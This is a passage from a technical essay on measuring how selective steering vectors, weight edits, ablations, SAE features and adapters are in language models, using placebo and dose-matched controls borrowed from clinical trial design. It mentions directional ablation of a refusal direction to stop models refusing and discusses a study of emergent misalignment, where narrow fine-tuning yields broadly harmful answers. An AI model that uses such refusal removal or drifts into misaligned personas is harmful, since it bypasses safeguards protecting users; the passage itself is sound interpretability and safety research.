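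| Part of the effect | Due to differing effects | Due to the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction's content | 0.010 | 0.312 | 0.322 |
| The response to any push | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.088 |
| Total | 0.050 | 0.360 | 0.410 |

Four fifths of the selectivity that seemed to come from the direction arises because in-scope inputs are easier to disturb. The direction's content causes most of the total effect, but its contribution is nearly the same for in-scope and out-of-scope inputs.

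What counts as content depends on the placebo. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal to the vector under test, so beating them is a narrow result. The tested vector's effect could still come from how the researchers built it, or from a general tendency to oppose the user. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares the vector for one ethical framework with the vector for a rival, and derives that the rival vector, unlike a random one, controls for everything the two requests share. For the medical assistant, a random placebo would leave any general effect of learned vectors in the content row. Using a vector learned for another purpose as the placebo would move at least some of that effect to the row below.

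Subtracting the control effect can also make weak evidence look strong. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which tests whether a reasoning model is ready to stop, fails a state if random interventions change the outcome too much, even when the target intervention changes it much more. This test is stricter than the one in the table above, and it makes sense when a large response to random interventions casts doubt on whether the effects simply add. The extra strictness matters less when the controls do almost nothing, as in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), where three sets of control vectors had effects near zero, compared with 0.124 for the real ones.

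### Placebos, doses and markers in clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a drug together with a rule for choosing patients. A placebo-controlled trial gives the comparison group an inactive treatment, so a difference in outcomes reflects the drug rather than the fact of being treated. That difference doesn't by itself show which patients benefit. In the AZISAST trial, patients with severe asthma took either low-dose azithromycin or a placebo for six months. The trial found no overall effect on flare-ups and infections, but it found opposite effects in patients with two different types of asthma. Similarly, comparing a vector with a placebo direction can show that the vector's content matters on average, but not which inputs it matters for.

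In a biomarker-strategy trial, doctors use a test to choose treatment for one group of patients, giving the new drug to those who test positive and standard treatment to the rest. They treat the comparison group without using the test, often giving everyone standard treatment. *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* describes a trial of whether a gene called ERCC1 could identify lung cancer patients who are resistant to the drug cisplatin. Patients in the comparison group received cisplatin and docetaxel, while those in the test group whose tumours appeared resistant received gemcitabine instead of cisplatin. If the test group had done better, the reason could have been that the test was useful or that gemcitabine was the better drug.

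Kunz, Jaki and Stallard analyse this confusion in *An alternative method to analyse the biomarker‐strategy design* (2018). Let q be the share of patients who test positive and r the share of the comparison group that gets the new drug. If the drug has the same effect on everyone, the expected difference between the groups is (q − r) times that effect. A test can therefore appear to help or harm patients even if it doesn't identify who benefits more from the drug.

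Their example uses lung function in asthma, with subgroup values assumed for illustration. The drug raises the score of marker-positive patients from 75 to 90 and lowers the score of marker-negative patients from 95 to 70. Half of the patients are marker-positive, so giving everyone the drug lowers the average score by 5. Their formula gives the following differences between the marker-guided group and the comparison group.

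| Comparison group treated with the drug | Useless marker | Perfect marker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −2.5 | +7.5 |
| A random half | 0 | +10 |
| Everybody | +2.5 | +12.5 |

Only the middle row gives the useless marker its correct value of zero. Kunz and colleagues call the requirement r = q the orthogonality condition. When it holds, the comparison tests only whether the drug works differently in the two kinds of patient and whether the marker can tell them apart. In steering, the top row corresponds to comparing a gate against no steering, the middle row against a dose-matched gate, and the bottom row against constant steering. An uninformative gate can look good in the top or bottom row, depending on whether steering helps on average.

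Trial designers often don't know q in advance, which is one reason Kunz and colleagues also propose separate tests for the drug, the marker and their interaction. A developer can first measure her gate's firing rate on other prompts, but steering may change the activations that the gate reads, and so how often it fires. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) checked this for six gating methods and found that the actual rates stayed within 0.04 of the target.

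The developer can also record more than doctors usually do. *Confirmatory prediction-driven RCTs in comparative effectiveness settings for cancer treatment* notes that if researchers never test the patients in the randomised group for the marker, they need strong assumptions to estimate the drug's effect in each subgroup from such a trial. A gate score takes almost no compute, so the developer can record it in every cell, including those where it doesn't affect the steering. She can also run the same prompt through all seven cells, whereas a patient gets only one treatment.

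*Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* lists another design, in which the comparison group follows the reverse of the marker strategy. The equivalent here is an inverted gate, which would fire wherever the real gate doesn't. For gates that act on whole inputs, testing the inverted gate adds no information, because exactly one of the two gates fires on each input, so their gaps must add up to the always-on gap (in the example, 0.41 − 0.31 = 0.10). For gates that act on single tokens, the gaps may not add up to the always-on gap, which would show that the effects at different tokens depend on each other.

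### A treatment rule against random assignment

Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, turn the comparison at equal dose into a general measure. A treatment rule f assigns treatment (1) or no treatment (0) to each person based on their characteristics. If it treats a share p_f of people, and Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without treatment, their measure is

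PAPE = E[Y(f) − p_f·Y(1) − (1 − p_f)·Y(0)].

This "population average prescriptive effect" is the average outcome under the rule minus the average outcome if the same share of people were treated at random. The paper's example compares a rule that treats 80% of people with one that treats 20%. The 80% rule does worse than treating a random 80%, while the 20% rule does better than treating a random 20%. Ranking the rules by average outcome would still put the 80% rule first, because the treatment is beneficial and that rule treats more people.

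The measure is the covariance of treatment and benefit. A person's outcome under the rule is Y(0) plus f times their benefit, Y(1) − Y(0). Substituting this into the definition leaves E[f·benefit] − p_f·E[benefit], so a rule gets credit only if the people it treats have a higher average benefit than the population.

The PAPE can also measure the rule's part of a selectivity gap if the developer counts the effect τ(x) as a benefit on in-scope inputs and as a harm on out-of-scope inputs. When the two groups are equal in size, the rule's part is the covariance of firing with twice this signed effect. This covariance equals the gap minus mean(p)·(τ_I − τ_O) and is 0.36 in the example. It includes C_I − C_O, so firing on responsive near misses lowers the rule's credit.

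Researchers can run such an experiment in two ways. They can assign treatment at random and work out afterwards how a rule would have done, or they can randomise people between the rule and a random rule that treats the same number, a design that *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) covers. Evaluating the rule afterwards can give less noisy estimates because it uses the whole sample for the same purpose. It also takes very little compute for a language model, because the developer can use one always-on run and one unsteered run to calculate the gap for any gate that acts on whole inputs, at any threshold.

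This doesn't work for gates that act on tokens. Imai and Li assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Separate prompts satisfy this assumption, but tokens in the same text don't, since steering one token changes what the model writes next. In *VERS*, where a probe gate leaves a reasoning model's useful doubt unsteered, each decision not to steer could let a whole run of doubt continue. The gate preserved more productive episodes of doubt than random skipping did, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones, so the productive share was lower, about 6% against 8%. Nobody could have computed these results from an always-on run.

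### Parallels in evidence selection and data filtering

Two studies outside steering have split the effect of a gate in similar ways. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (Zhang, Catalano and colleagues, 2026) studies medical assistants that consult tools, such as programs that measure structures in an eye scan. A separate model checks each tool's output and decides whether the answering model sees it. This checker could improve answers by passing on better evidence or simply by passing on less. The paper therefore compares it with a random gate that admits the same number of outputs in each case. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points, are as follows.

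| Task | Gain over admitting everything | From admitting less | From choosing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma screening | +10.3 | +1.0 | +9.3 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | +1.6 | −1.8 | +3.4 |
| Medical questions | +0.55 | −0.49 | +1.04 |

On the X-rays, the checker looks barely better than admitting everything, because the loss from using fewer X-rays offsets about half of the gain from selecting them well. A developer who compares her gate only with constant steering could likewise underestimate how much its selection helps.

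Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula for the gain from choosing better. The gain is approximately the number of available outputs times the covariance between admitting an output and how much that output would help on its own. The formula is exact when the checker admits none, one or all of the outputs. Otherwise, it leaves out interactions between them. Across several hundred artificial gates, the formula's estimates ranked the actual gains fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.86 for glaucoma and 0.75 for X-rays. The glaucoma result is limited evidence for the approximation, because each case had only three outputs and the real checker admitted none, one or all of them in 71% of cases. Interactions could matter much more for a steering gate that fires on dozens of tokens.

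Their random gate admits as many outputs as the checker in each case, so it keeps any skill the checker has in recognising cases that need less evidence. Matching only the total number of admitted outputs would remove this skill as well. Han, Kim and Jeon study this distinction for filters on training data in *Counterfactual Gate—Support Decomposition* (2026). A quality filter removes bad examples, but it may also remove far more of one topic than another, and a random subset of the same size doesn't reproduce that change in the mix of topics. They build four training sets of equal size, one for each combination of filtered or unfiltered examples and the original or changed mix. The filter's total effect is then exactly the sum of the effect of selection within topics, the effect of the changed mix, and their interaction.

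A filter on Korean-English search data produced 29.2 extra correct answers in total. Selection within topics contributed 29.7, the changed mix of topics 0.0, and the interaction −0.5. To judge which numbers were meaningful, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis 200 times with random filters that passed the same share of examples. Selection was well above the resulting threshold of 14.0. On Korean-Japanese data, it barely exceeded the threshold (5.6 against 5.0), and they call that result marginal. They do not treat the other two components as zero, because the experiment may have been too small to detect them.

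The equivalent for steering is two dose-matched gates. One fires at the same rate on all inputs, and the other matches the real gate's rate separately in scope and out of scope. In the near-miss example, the first has a gap of 0.05, the second 0.41, and the real gate 0.35. The real gate therefore gains 0.36 by firing more often in scope and loses 0.06 by choosing the wrong inputs within each group. Han and colleagues treat the change in mix as a possible side effect of filtering, but it is the main purpose of a steering gate.

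Some comparisons are impossible to build. In a set of maths problems, Han and colleagues' filter rejected every example of two of the four problem types, so no filtered training set, however small, can keep the original mix. An explicit steering gate rarely causes this problem, because the developer can switch it on for any input. A weight edit has no such switch, and an activation that the edit maps to zero receives no push in any cell.

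### When neither part works alone

One could object that credit can't be divided between parts that only work together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gate fires on all in-scope inputs and no others, the real direction raises refusals by 0.5 wherever it is written, and the placebo does nothing.

| Selection rule | Gap, real direction | Gap, placebo direction |
|---|---|---|
| Real gate | 0.5 | 0 |
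| Dose-matched gate | 0 | 0 |

The real gate with a placebo produces no refusals, and the real direction with a random gate produces refusals at the same rate in both groups. Neither part creates selectivity without the other, so the whole gap is an interaction. This is an ordinary case in which the gate and the refusal vector both work exactly as intended. Even in the earlier example, 0.312 of the 0.410 is an interaction in this sense.

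The gate raises the gap by 0.5 when added last but does not raise it when added first. In demography, *The groupwise decomposition* (Paglino, 2026) shows that a subgroup's contribution to a population's life expectancy likewise depends on whether one adds the subgroup to the reference population or removes it from the total. Averaging the two values makes the contributions add up exactly. Here, the average gives 0.25 each to the gate and the direction, while the Kitagawa formula gives all 0.5 to the rule.

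These answers differ because the two methods explain different things. Kitagawa's formula takes the vector as given and attributes its larger effect on in-scope inputs to the gate, which fires only on those inputs. Averaging divides the gain from using both parts instead of a random gate and a placebo, and the equal split is only a fair convention. The objection is therefore right about percentages. A statement such as "70% of the selectivity comes from the gate" has no meaning until its author specifies the replacements and how the calculation treats the interaction.

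Several claims don't depend on a convention for dividing credit between the rule and the direction. Replacing either part with its control removes the full 0.5 gap, so both are necessary relative to those controls. The gate determines which inputs the intervention affects, since the direction produces no gap when it is always on. The direction's content determines what happens to those inputs, since the placebo has no effect. The developer can also predict how much an improvement would help. For example, if the gate missed a tenth of the in-scope inputs, fixing it would add 0.05 to the gap.

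The split is less reliable when the gate selects tokens and the response depends on the dose. A vector might cause clear refusals when written at a few tokens but gibberish when written at all of them. The always-on cell would then show no refusals in either group, and the developer would wrongly conclude that τ is zero. She could still compare the real gate with a dose-matched gate that steers the same number of tokens per prompt, because this comparison doesn't rely on the always-on cell to estimate the vector's effect.

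## Interventions whose selection rule is built into the arithmetic

Weight edits and several popular ways of changing activations have no separate gate, because an inner product with the activation sets the size of the change. They make that change along a vector that may or may not be the one used in the inner product. An experimenter can still replace either the inner product or the direction of the change, but she first has to write the intervention in a form that shows both.

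### Rank-one changes

The simplest weight edit adds the product of a column vector v and a row vector uᵀ to a matrix W:

ΔW = v·uᵀ

Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, because every column of ΔW is a multiple of v. When an activation h enters the matrix, the edit adds

ΔW·h = v·(u·h)

to the output. The number u·h is the selection rule and v is the write direction. Doubling u and halving v leaves the edit unchanged, so we can give v length one and let u carry the strength.

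Unlike a gate, this rule has no threshold. The push is proportional to the inner product of h and u, and it reverses direction when the inner product is negative. An input is left unchanged only if h is perpendicular to u, which is unlikely because activations in trained models tend to share a few large, nearly constant entries. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses those entries to build a threshold. If m is a vector with m·h ≈ 1 on every input, replacing u with u − t·m lowers the inner product by about t on every input.

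The threshold creates an off state only if something then suppresses the negative values. In a feed-forward block, the nonlinearity does most of the suppression. Each block is a sum of units, and each unit adds φ(u·h)·v, where φ is small for negative inputs. An unmodified model therefore already contains thousands of paired read and write directions (u and v). Oskin used one little-used unit to install the rule "after token A, predict token B", with a read direction derived from A and a write direction derived from B. Where A occurred, B rose from rank 578 to rank 1 among the predicted tokens. Elsewhere its rank barely moved (778 to 782), and the model's loss on ordinary text rose by 0.25%.

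### The ROME update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by changing one matrix W₀ in a feed-forward block. Let k be the activation that enters the matrix when the prompt mentions the subject of the fact, and let y be an output that would make the model give the new answer. Editors call k the key and y the value. The edit Δ must satisfy (W₀ + Δ)k = y, but many matrices do. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, describe ROME as choosing the one that least disturbs a set of other keys, the columns of a matrix K₀:

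minimise ‖ΔK₀‖² subject to Δk = r, where r = y − W₀k.

Let C = K₀K₀ᵀ. Editors often call this matrix the key covariance, although they don't subtract the mean. The quantity to minimise is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives 2ΔC = λkᵀ, where λ is a vector of multipliers, so Δ = ½λkᵀC⁻¹. The constraint then requires ½λ = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and the solution is

Δ = r · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

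This is a rank-one change that writes along r and reads with u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Because u·k = 1, the edited prompt receives exactly r. The new answer affects only what the edit writes, and the preserved keys affect only what it reads. (The key k affects both, since r depends on W₀k.)

A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for every question and the second measures medical content. The developer wants to edit the response to medical questions, which have the key (1, 1), and preserve the responses to the jam-jar question at (1, 0.5) and a recipe question at (1, 0). Summing the outer product of each preserved key with itself gives C = [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 0.25]], and the formula then gives u = (−0.2, 1.2). If she left out C by replacing it with the identity matrix, she would get u = (0.5, 0.5). The outputs in the table also have two entries,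 one for refusing and one for answering in French.

| Question | Key | Without C, writes refusal | With C, writes refusal | With C, writes French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Jam jars | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| Recipe | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | (0, −0.2) |

Without the covariance C, the recipe question gets half the push because it is a question. Including C makes the edit rely less on what the keys share, which reduces the sum of the squared pushes on the preserved questions from 0.81 to 0.20. The recipe question now gets a small push away from refusal. This change to the read direction changed which questions the edit affected. The last column shows a change to the write direction, which altered the edit's effect on those questions but left the size of every push the same. Whether a push of 0.4 is enough to cause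 a refusal depends on the rest of the network.

Oskin ran a similar comparison on a 12-layer language model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. Replacing C⁻¹ with the identity still brought the target token to rank five, but promoted it seventy times as far everywhere else. He then restored C and replaced the value, which the published method finds by gradient descent, with the direction that raises the target token's score. The original value brought the token to rank one and added 0.611 nats to the model's loss (a nat is the natural-log unit of loss), while the substitute brought it into the top ten and added 0.068. At other positions, the token's rank became 0.80 times its starting value with the original and 0.81 times with the substitute. Changing the value therefore altered the edit's strength and the loss it added, but barely changed its specificity. The comparison covers one small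 model and doesn't equalise the effect on the target, though that is unlikely to explain a seventyfold difference. It also doesn't test whether factual edits in larger models reach the right prompts.

### Directional ablation

Directional ablation removes a direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Directional ablation replaces an activation h with h′ = h − (v·h)v, where v is a unit vector. The same vector sets the size of the change, through v·h, and is what the intervention writes, with a minus sign. Afterwards, v·h′ = 0. Arditi and colleagues (2024) used this operation to stop models from refusing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that ablating v from the input of a matrix W is equivalent to replacing W with W − (Wv)vᵀ, a rank-one edit.

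Ablation can therefore be selective without any gate. Removing a refusal direction v greatly changes the activation for a dangerous request if that activation has a large component along v, and doesn't change the activation for a recipe question if it has none. This difference is easy to mistake for evidence that v means something different in the two contexts. Ablation loses this selectivity if every activation has the same large component along v, because it then shifts all inputs equally, as plain steering does.

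An experimenter can separate the two roles by reading with one vector and removing another.

| Intervention | What sets the size | What it writes | What comparing it with ablation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| h − (v·h)v | v | v | (ordinary ablation) |
| h − c·v | Nothing, c is constant | v | Whether reading the input matters |
| h − (u·h)v | Another direction u | v | Whether it matters which property it reads |
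| h − (v·h)w | v | A placebo direction w | Whether the content of v matters |

The constant c should be the average of v·h over the test inputs, so that the average push stays the same. In the third row, u can be rescaled so that the mean square of u·h equals that of v·h. A random u rescaled this way is equivalent to a dose-matched gate. In the last row, w needs the same length as v. This row controls for the push, since v itself remains in the activation.

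The third row could also help a developer who wants her assistant to stop refusing medical questions but keep refusing dangerous requests. She could read with her medical probe, u, and subtract the refusal direction, v. She would have to choose the scale carefully, because u·h may be larger than the amount of refusal in the activation, and subtracting too much would push the model past neutral. If u·v = 1, the operation removes everything u detects, since u·h′ = u·h − (u·h)(u·v) = 0, but it may leave some of the v component in the activation.

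### Features and adapters

Sparse autoencoders store the two roles as separate weights. The encoder computes a strength for each feature j,

z_j = σ(e_j·h + b_j),

where σ is a nonlinearity and b_j a bias that can act as a threshold. The decoder reconstructs the activation as the sum of z_j·d_j over all features, plus a constant. The encoder vector e_j is thus a read direction and the decoder vector d_j a write direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and nothing in that objective requires e_j and d_j to be equal. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) follows a common convention in calling the decoder vector itself "the feature", which leaves the encoder out of the name.

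How much the encoder matters depends on how the experimenter steers. If she adds α·d_j to every activation, she doesn't use the encoder, so the intervention has no selection rule. If she multiplies the feature's strength by c, the activation changes by (c − 1)·z_j·d_j, so the encoder determines which activations change. If she instead sets the strength to a fixed value c, the activation changes by (c − z_j)·d_j, which is largest where the feature was inactive, so the same feature can produce the opposite pattern of selectivity.

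Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, so the name describes what the encoder detects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately for the input patterns they capture and for their effect on the model's output. Few features scored highly on both. Discarding those with low output scores made steering two to three times better, close to supervised methods. A feature that activates on medical questions may therefore be a poor vector for making the model refuse them, like the accurate probes in the first section.

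Statistical association with the output doesn't solve the problem either. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined the ten features per task whose scores had the largest coefficients for the model's answer. Those coefficients were two orders of magnitude larger than the measured effects of steering. The steering was weak, changing the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1%, so the result reflects the model's sensitivity to small changes and is little evidence about strong steering.

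LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters have the same two roles. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing W and training a small addition, ΔW = BA. At rank one, A is a single row that reads the input and B is a single column that writes to the output. An experimenter could train one adapter to refuse medical questions and another, on the same matrix, to answer legal questions in French, then combine the first adapter's A with the second's B. If A is the source of the selectivity, the hybrid should answer medical questions in French and leave answers to legal questions unchanged. Oskin's test of ROME has the same design, but its two halves are computed from formulas instead of trained.

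The swap has several complications. Reversing the signs of both A and B leaves an adapter unchanged, so each half's sign is arbitrary, and a hybrid may push in the wrong direction until the experimenter corrects the sign. At higher ranks, even the pairing between rows of A and columns of B is arbitrary, because BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix M. The experimenter can then swap only the full set of rows or the full set of columns, and must choose how to match rows to columns. When adapters sit on several layers, the output of one also changes the input to the next.

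### The patching illusion

Using the same vector to read and write doesn't guarantee that it reads and writes the same thing. Makelov and colleagues showed this for activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one prompt into a run on another. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along v, an experimenter computes

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

If the model then behaves as though B had some property of A, v still may not represent that property. It may be the sum of two unrelated directions. Activations along the first differ between the prompts but have no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. Activations along the second could affect the output but are normally the same on both prompts, so they call it dormant. The difference along the disconnected direction determines how far the intervention pushes the activation along v, and this push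 changes the output because it also moves the activation along the dormant direction.

Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is always x. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the input 5, even though the patch leaves the third value unchanged. Patching along the first or second value alone would leave the output at 1.

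Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The right answer is Mary, and the model uses the order of the two names to find it. The researchers used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to look for a direction along which a patch would make the model behave as though the names had swapped places. They ran it on the hidden activations of a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and on the residual stream just after that block. The table shows how far each patch reduced the log-odds of the right name, where 100% means that the model favoured neither name on average.

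| What the patch copied | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only its connected part | 14% | 128% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 14% |

In the feed-forward block, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, even though that part can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, the connected part was enough. No direction there is disconnected from everything, so "connected" means readable by three attention heads that earlier work had identified as using the signal. The feed-forward block also had a working direction when its weights were replaced with random ones, which suggests that such directions come from the geometry of a large layer rather than from anything the model learned about names.

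Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. Their example is the toy network's third value, which carries the signal by construction. The output weights ignore part of that direction, yet removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so a patch from 5 into 1 outputs 1.8.

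That calculation uses the remaining part at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to that length to make the loss larger. In the toy network, rescaling instead restores the full effect, even for the supposedly illusory direction, because only one combination of the three hidden values affects the output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between its directions artificial, since rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles.

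Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, where patching the learned direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a large percentage change in log-odds can mean very little, for instance when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 47% reduction in log-odds lowers this to roughly 6 to 1. The patch therefore had a real effect for one component, though it was too weak to change most answers.

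Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed a factual answer, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but trained and tested each one on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer and would probably not work on other facts.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation of the unmodified model. Both sides agree that the part of v that determines the size of the push can differ from the part that determines its effect, which is the important point for an intervention's selectivity. An experimenter who patches or ablates a direction in a feed-forward block should therefore split it into these parts and test them separately, or work in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

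The same mathematics connects ablation with ROME. ROME can choose its read and write directions freely, while ablation uses one vector for both. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found single vectors, with no restriction on length, whose ablation closely imitated ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. Each vector had a connected part that produced the required output and a disconnected part that adjusted what the vector read. When they removed the disconnected part, the edits had almost no effect. This may explain why ROME can change a fact in layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023.

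### A write that needs a reader

The dormant direction in the toy network has an effect as soon as anything writes to it, but some directions in the residual stream have little effect on the output until a later component reads them. Oskin tested this by writing a direction at layer 8, on 10% of token positions, and measuring how much this promoted an unrelated target token. He also installed a feed-forward unit at layer 10 that read the written direction and promoted the target. The write alone promoted the token by a factor of 1.1, the reader alone by 1.0, and the two together by 3.5. The combination added 0.13 nats to the loss.

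The effect was largest for a random direction that nothing in the original model had learned to read, so the direction's meaning came from the reader. This implies that the effect of writing a steering vector v depends on which later components have read directions that overlap with v.

In a related experiment, Oskin used a reader that the model had learned in training. He took the read direction of a unit in layer 10 and wrote it into the residual stream at layer 8. The token that this unit promotes rose from rank 1,116 to rank 32. With the unit's output switched off, the same write moved the token only from rank 981 to rank 869, so about 90% of the promotion went through that unit. Across twelve units, this share averaged 86%. It fell to 55% when he estimated the direction from each unit's activations instead of copying it from the weights.

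He also built a two-layer circuit in which an attention head marks certain positions and a later unit responds to the mark. He varied only the number of positions used to estimate the unit's read direction. The target's rank was 5.1 times better at marked positions than elsewhere when he used two positions, and 71.6 times better when he used the full sample. The ratio stayed at 71.6 when he replaced the random marker with directions taken from the model's own representations, as long as he measured the read direction again each time. In this circuit, selectivity depended on how accurately he estimated the read direction, not on which marker he chose.

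Even a precise selection rule can affect tokens it didn't select, because attention carries changes from one token to others. When Oskin wrote a direction before the first layer, the change at unedited positions was 40% as large as at edited ones. Near the top of the model, this fell to 4%. A gate that chooses tokens early in the network therefore doesn't fully control which tokens the intervention affects.

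These results come from one small model that Oskin trained for the purpose, and he built most of the readers himself. They show that a write can depend on a reader, but not how often ordinary steering vectors depend on one. His analysis also assumes that a feed-forward block reads what attention has just written, so it does not cover models that run the two in parallel, such as Pythia.

### Reading and writing in emergent misalignment

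In a larger experiment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process identical responses, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. The differences between the activations gave a small set of directions, which he calls the carrier.

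He then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing the carrier from the activations on every pass, which is directional ablation with several directions at once. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. When he added the carrier to the original model, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the dose, reaching 45.4%.

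In another run, he left the activations alone and removed the carrier from the weight gradient, so that the trained matrices couldn't learn to write along it. This had no effect (26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction). In ΔW = v·uᵀ, the restriction limits v but not u. Fine-tuning could still change what the matrices read, or write along other directions that later layers convert into the carrier. The original weights could also keep writing the carrier. Ablating the carrier from the activations blocks all of these routes at the layers where the ablation is applied.

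Edits made after training support the same conclusion. The carrier's directions made up only 0.3% of one fine-tuned model's weight change, and subtracting that part didn't selectively reduce misalignment. In another test, Nadaf prevented the model's output matrices from writing along the carrier, then injected the carrier from outside. Misaligned behaviour returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. That result would be expected if the edit disabled some of the components that write the carrier but left those that read it intact.

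Nadaf found that fine-tuning concentrated its changes in a separate set of weight directions, the write core. Blocking it during training lowered his log-probability measure of misalignment by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random set of the same size. With prompts as the unit of analysis, the paper's own standard, the reduction was 0.647 but narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.052). Blocking the write core also made the model worse at portraying a competent bad character on request.

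The percentages alone make the contrast between activations and gradients look cleaner than it is. Nadaf trained seven types of matrix in the run that ablated activations but only two in the run that restricted gradients, so he compares each run with its own control and doesn't treat them as one operation applied in two places. Ablation also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on his measure, so it may have removed the capacity to play any bad character rather than a specific source of misalignment. Ablating the carrier only after training removed just 36% of the misaligned answers, so the trained model may have other ways to express them. All the results come from one model. Nadaf interprets the carrier and the write core as two sides of one structure, but he didn't measure how much they overlap.

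## Placebo directions: testing what is written

An experimenter can test whether the content of a write direction matters by replacing it with a placebo direction while keeping the layer, token positions, dose and any gate the same. The developer of the medical assistant would swap her refusal vector for a placebo, run the same questions and count the refusals again. If the placebo produces nearly as many, the refusals came from adding a vector at that dose rather than from what her vector contains. The result depends on how similar the placebo is to the real vector and on how she matches the dose.

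### What each placebo rules out

The simplest placebo is a random vector of the same length as the real one. The developer draws each entry from a normal distribution and rescales the result. The cosine between such a vector and any fixed vector averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d for activations with d entries. For 5,000 entries this is 0.014, so the placebo contains almost nothing of the real vector. If the placebo has a much weaker effect, the real vector's length alone can't explain the refusals. But later layers may barely respond to a random direction, because normal activations vary mostly along a few directions. A random combination of those directions (the leading principal components) is a harder test.

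A shuffled-label vector follows the same recipe as the real one, but with unreliable labels. The refusal vector is the average of the differences dᵢ between the activations for a refused question and a matched answered one. For the placebo, the developer flips a coin for each pair and swaps its two labels on heads, which reverses the sign of dᵢ:

v_shuf = (1/n) · Σ εᵢ·dᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

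This is also the definition of a sign-randomised vector, so for paired examples the two names refer to the same placebo. The placebo uses the same examples, layer and averaging as the real vector, so if the real vector has a stronger effect, the consistent labels must contribute to it.

A real vector for another concept is also built from consistently labeled examples. If a vector for answering in French caused as many refusals as the refusal vector, the refusals wouldn't depend on anything specific to refusing.

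The developer can scale any of these placebos to the same length as the real vector, or until it changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

| Placebo | What a much weaker effect rules out | What could still explain the real vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Any push of this length would do | Anything the recipe picks up, intended or not |
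| Random combination of the main activation directions | Any push along normal variation would do | Anything more specific in the examples |
| Shuffled-label or sign-randomised vector | The examples and the recipe would do without the labels | Another difference between the labelled groups, such as topic |
| Real vector for another concept | Any consistently labelled contrast would do | Content that the two concepts don't share, intended or not |
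| Any of these, matched on output disturbance | General disruption of the output would do | Disruption that affects mainly the tested prompts |

### Matching the dose

Equal length is easy to arrange for a steering vector, but a weight edit needs a formula. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, tested edits that make a model less likely to produce certain words. They computed a unit vector u, a weighted average of the output-layer vectors for those words. They then removed part of what each matrix writes along u:

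W′ = W − α·u(uᵀW)

The size of this change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is α‖uᵀW‖. A random unit vector r at the same α produces a change of size α‖rᵀW‖, which is usually different because a matrix writes more along some directions than others. For equal sizes, the control needs the strength

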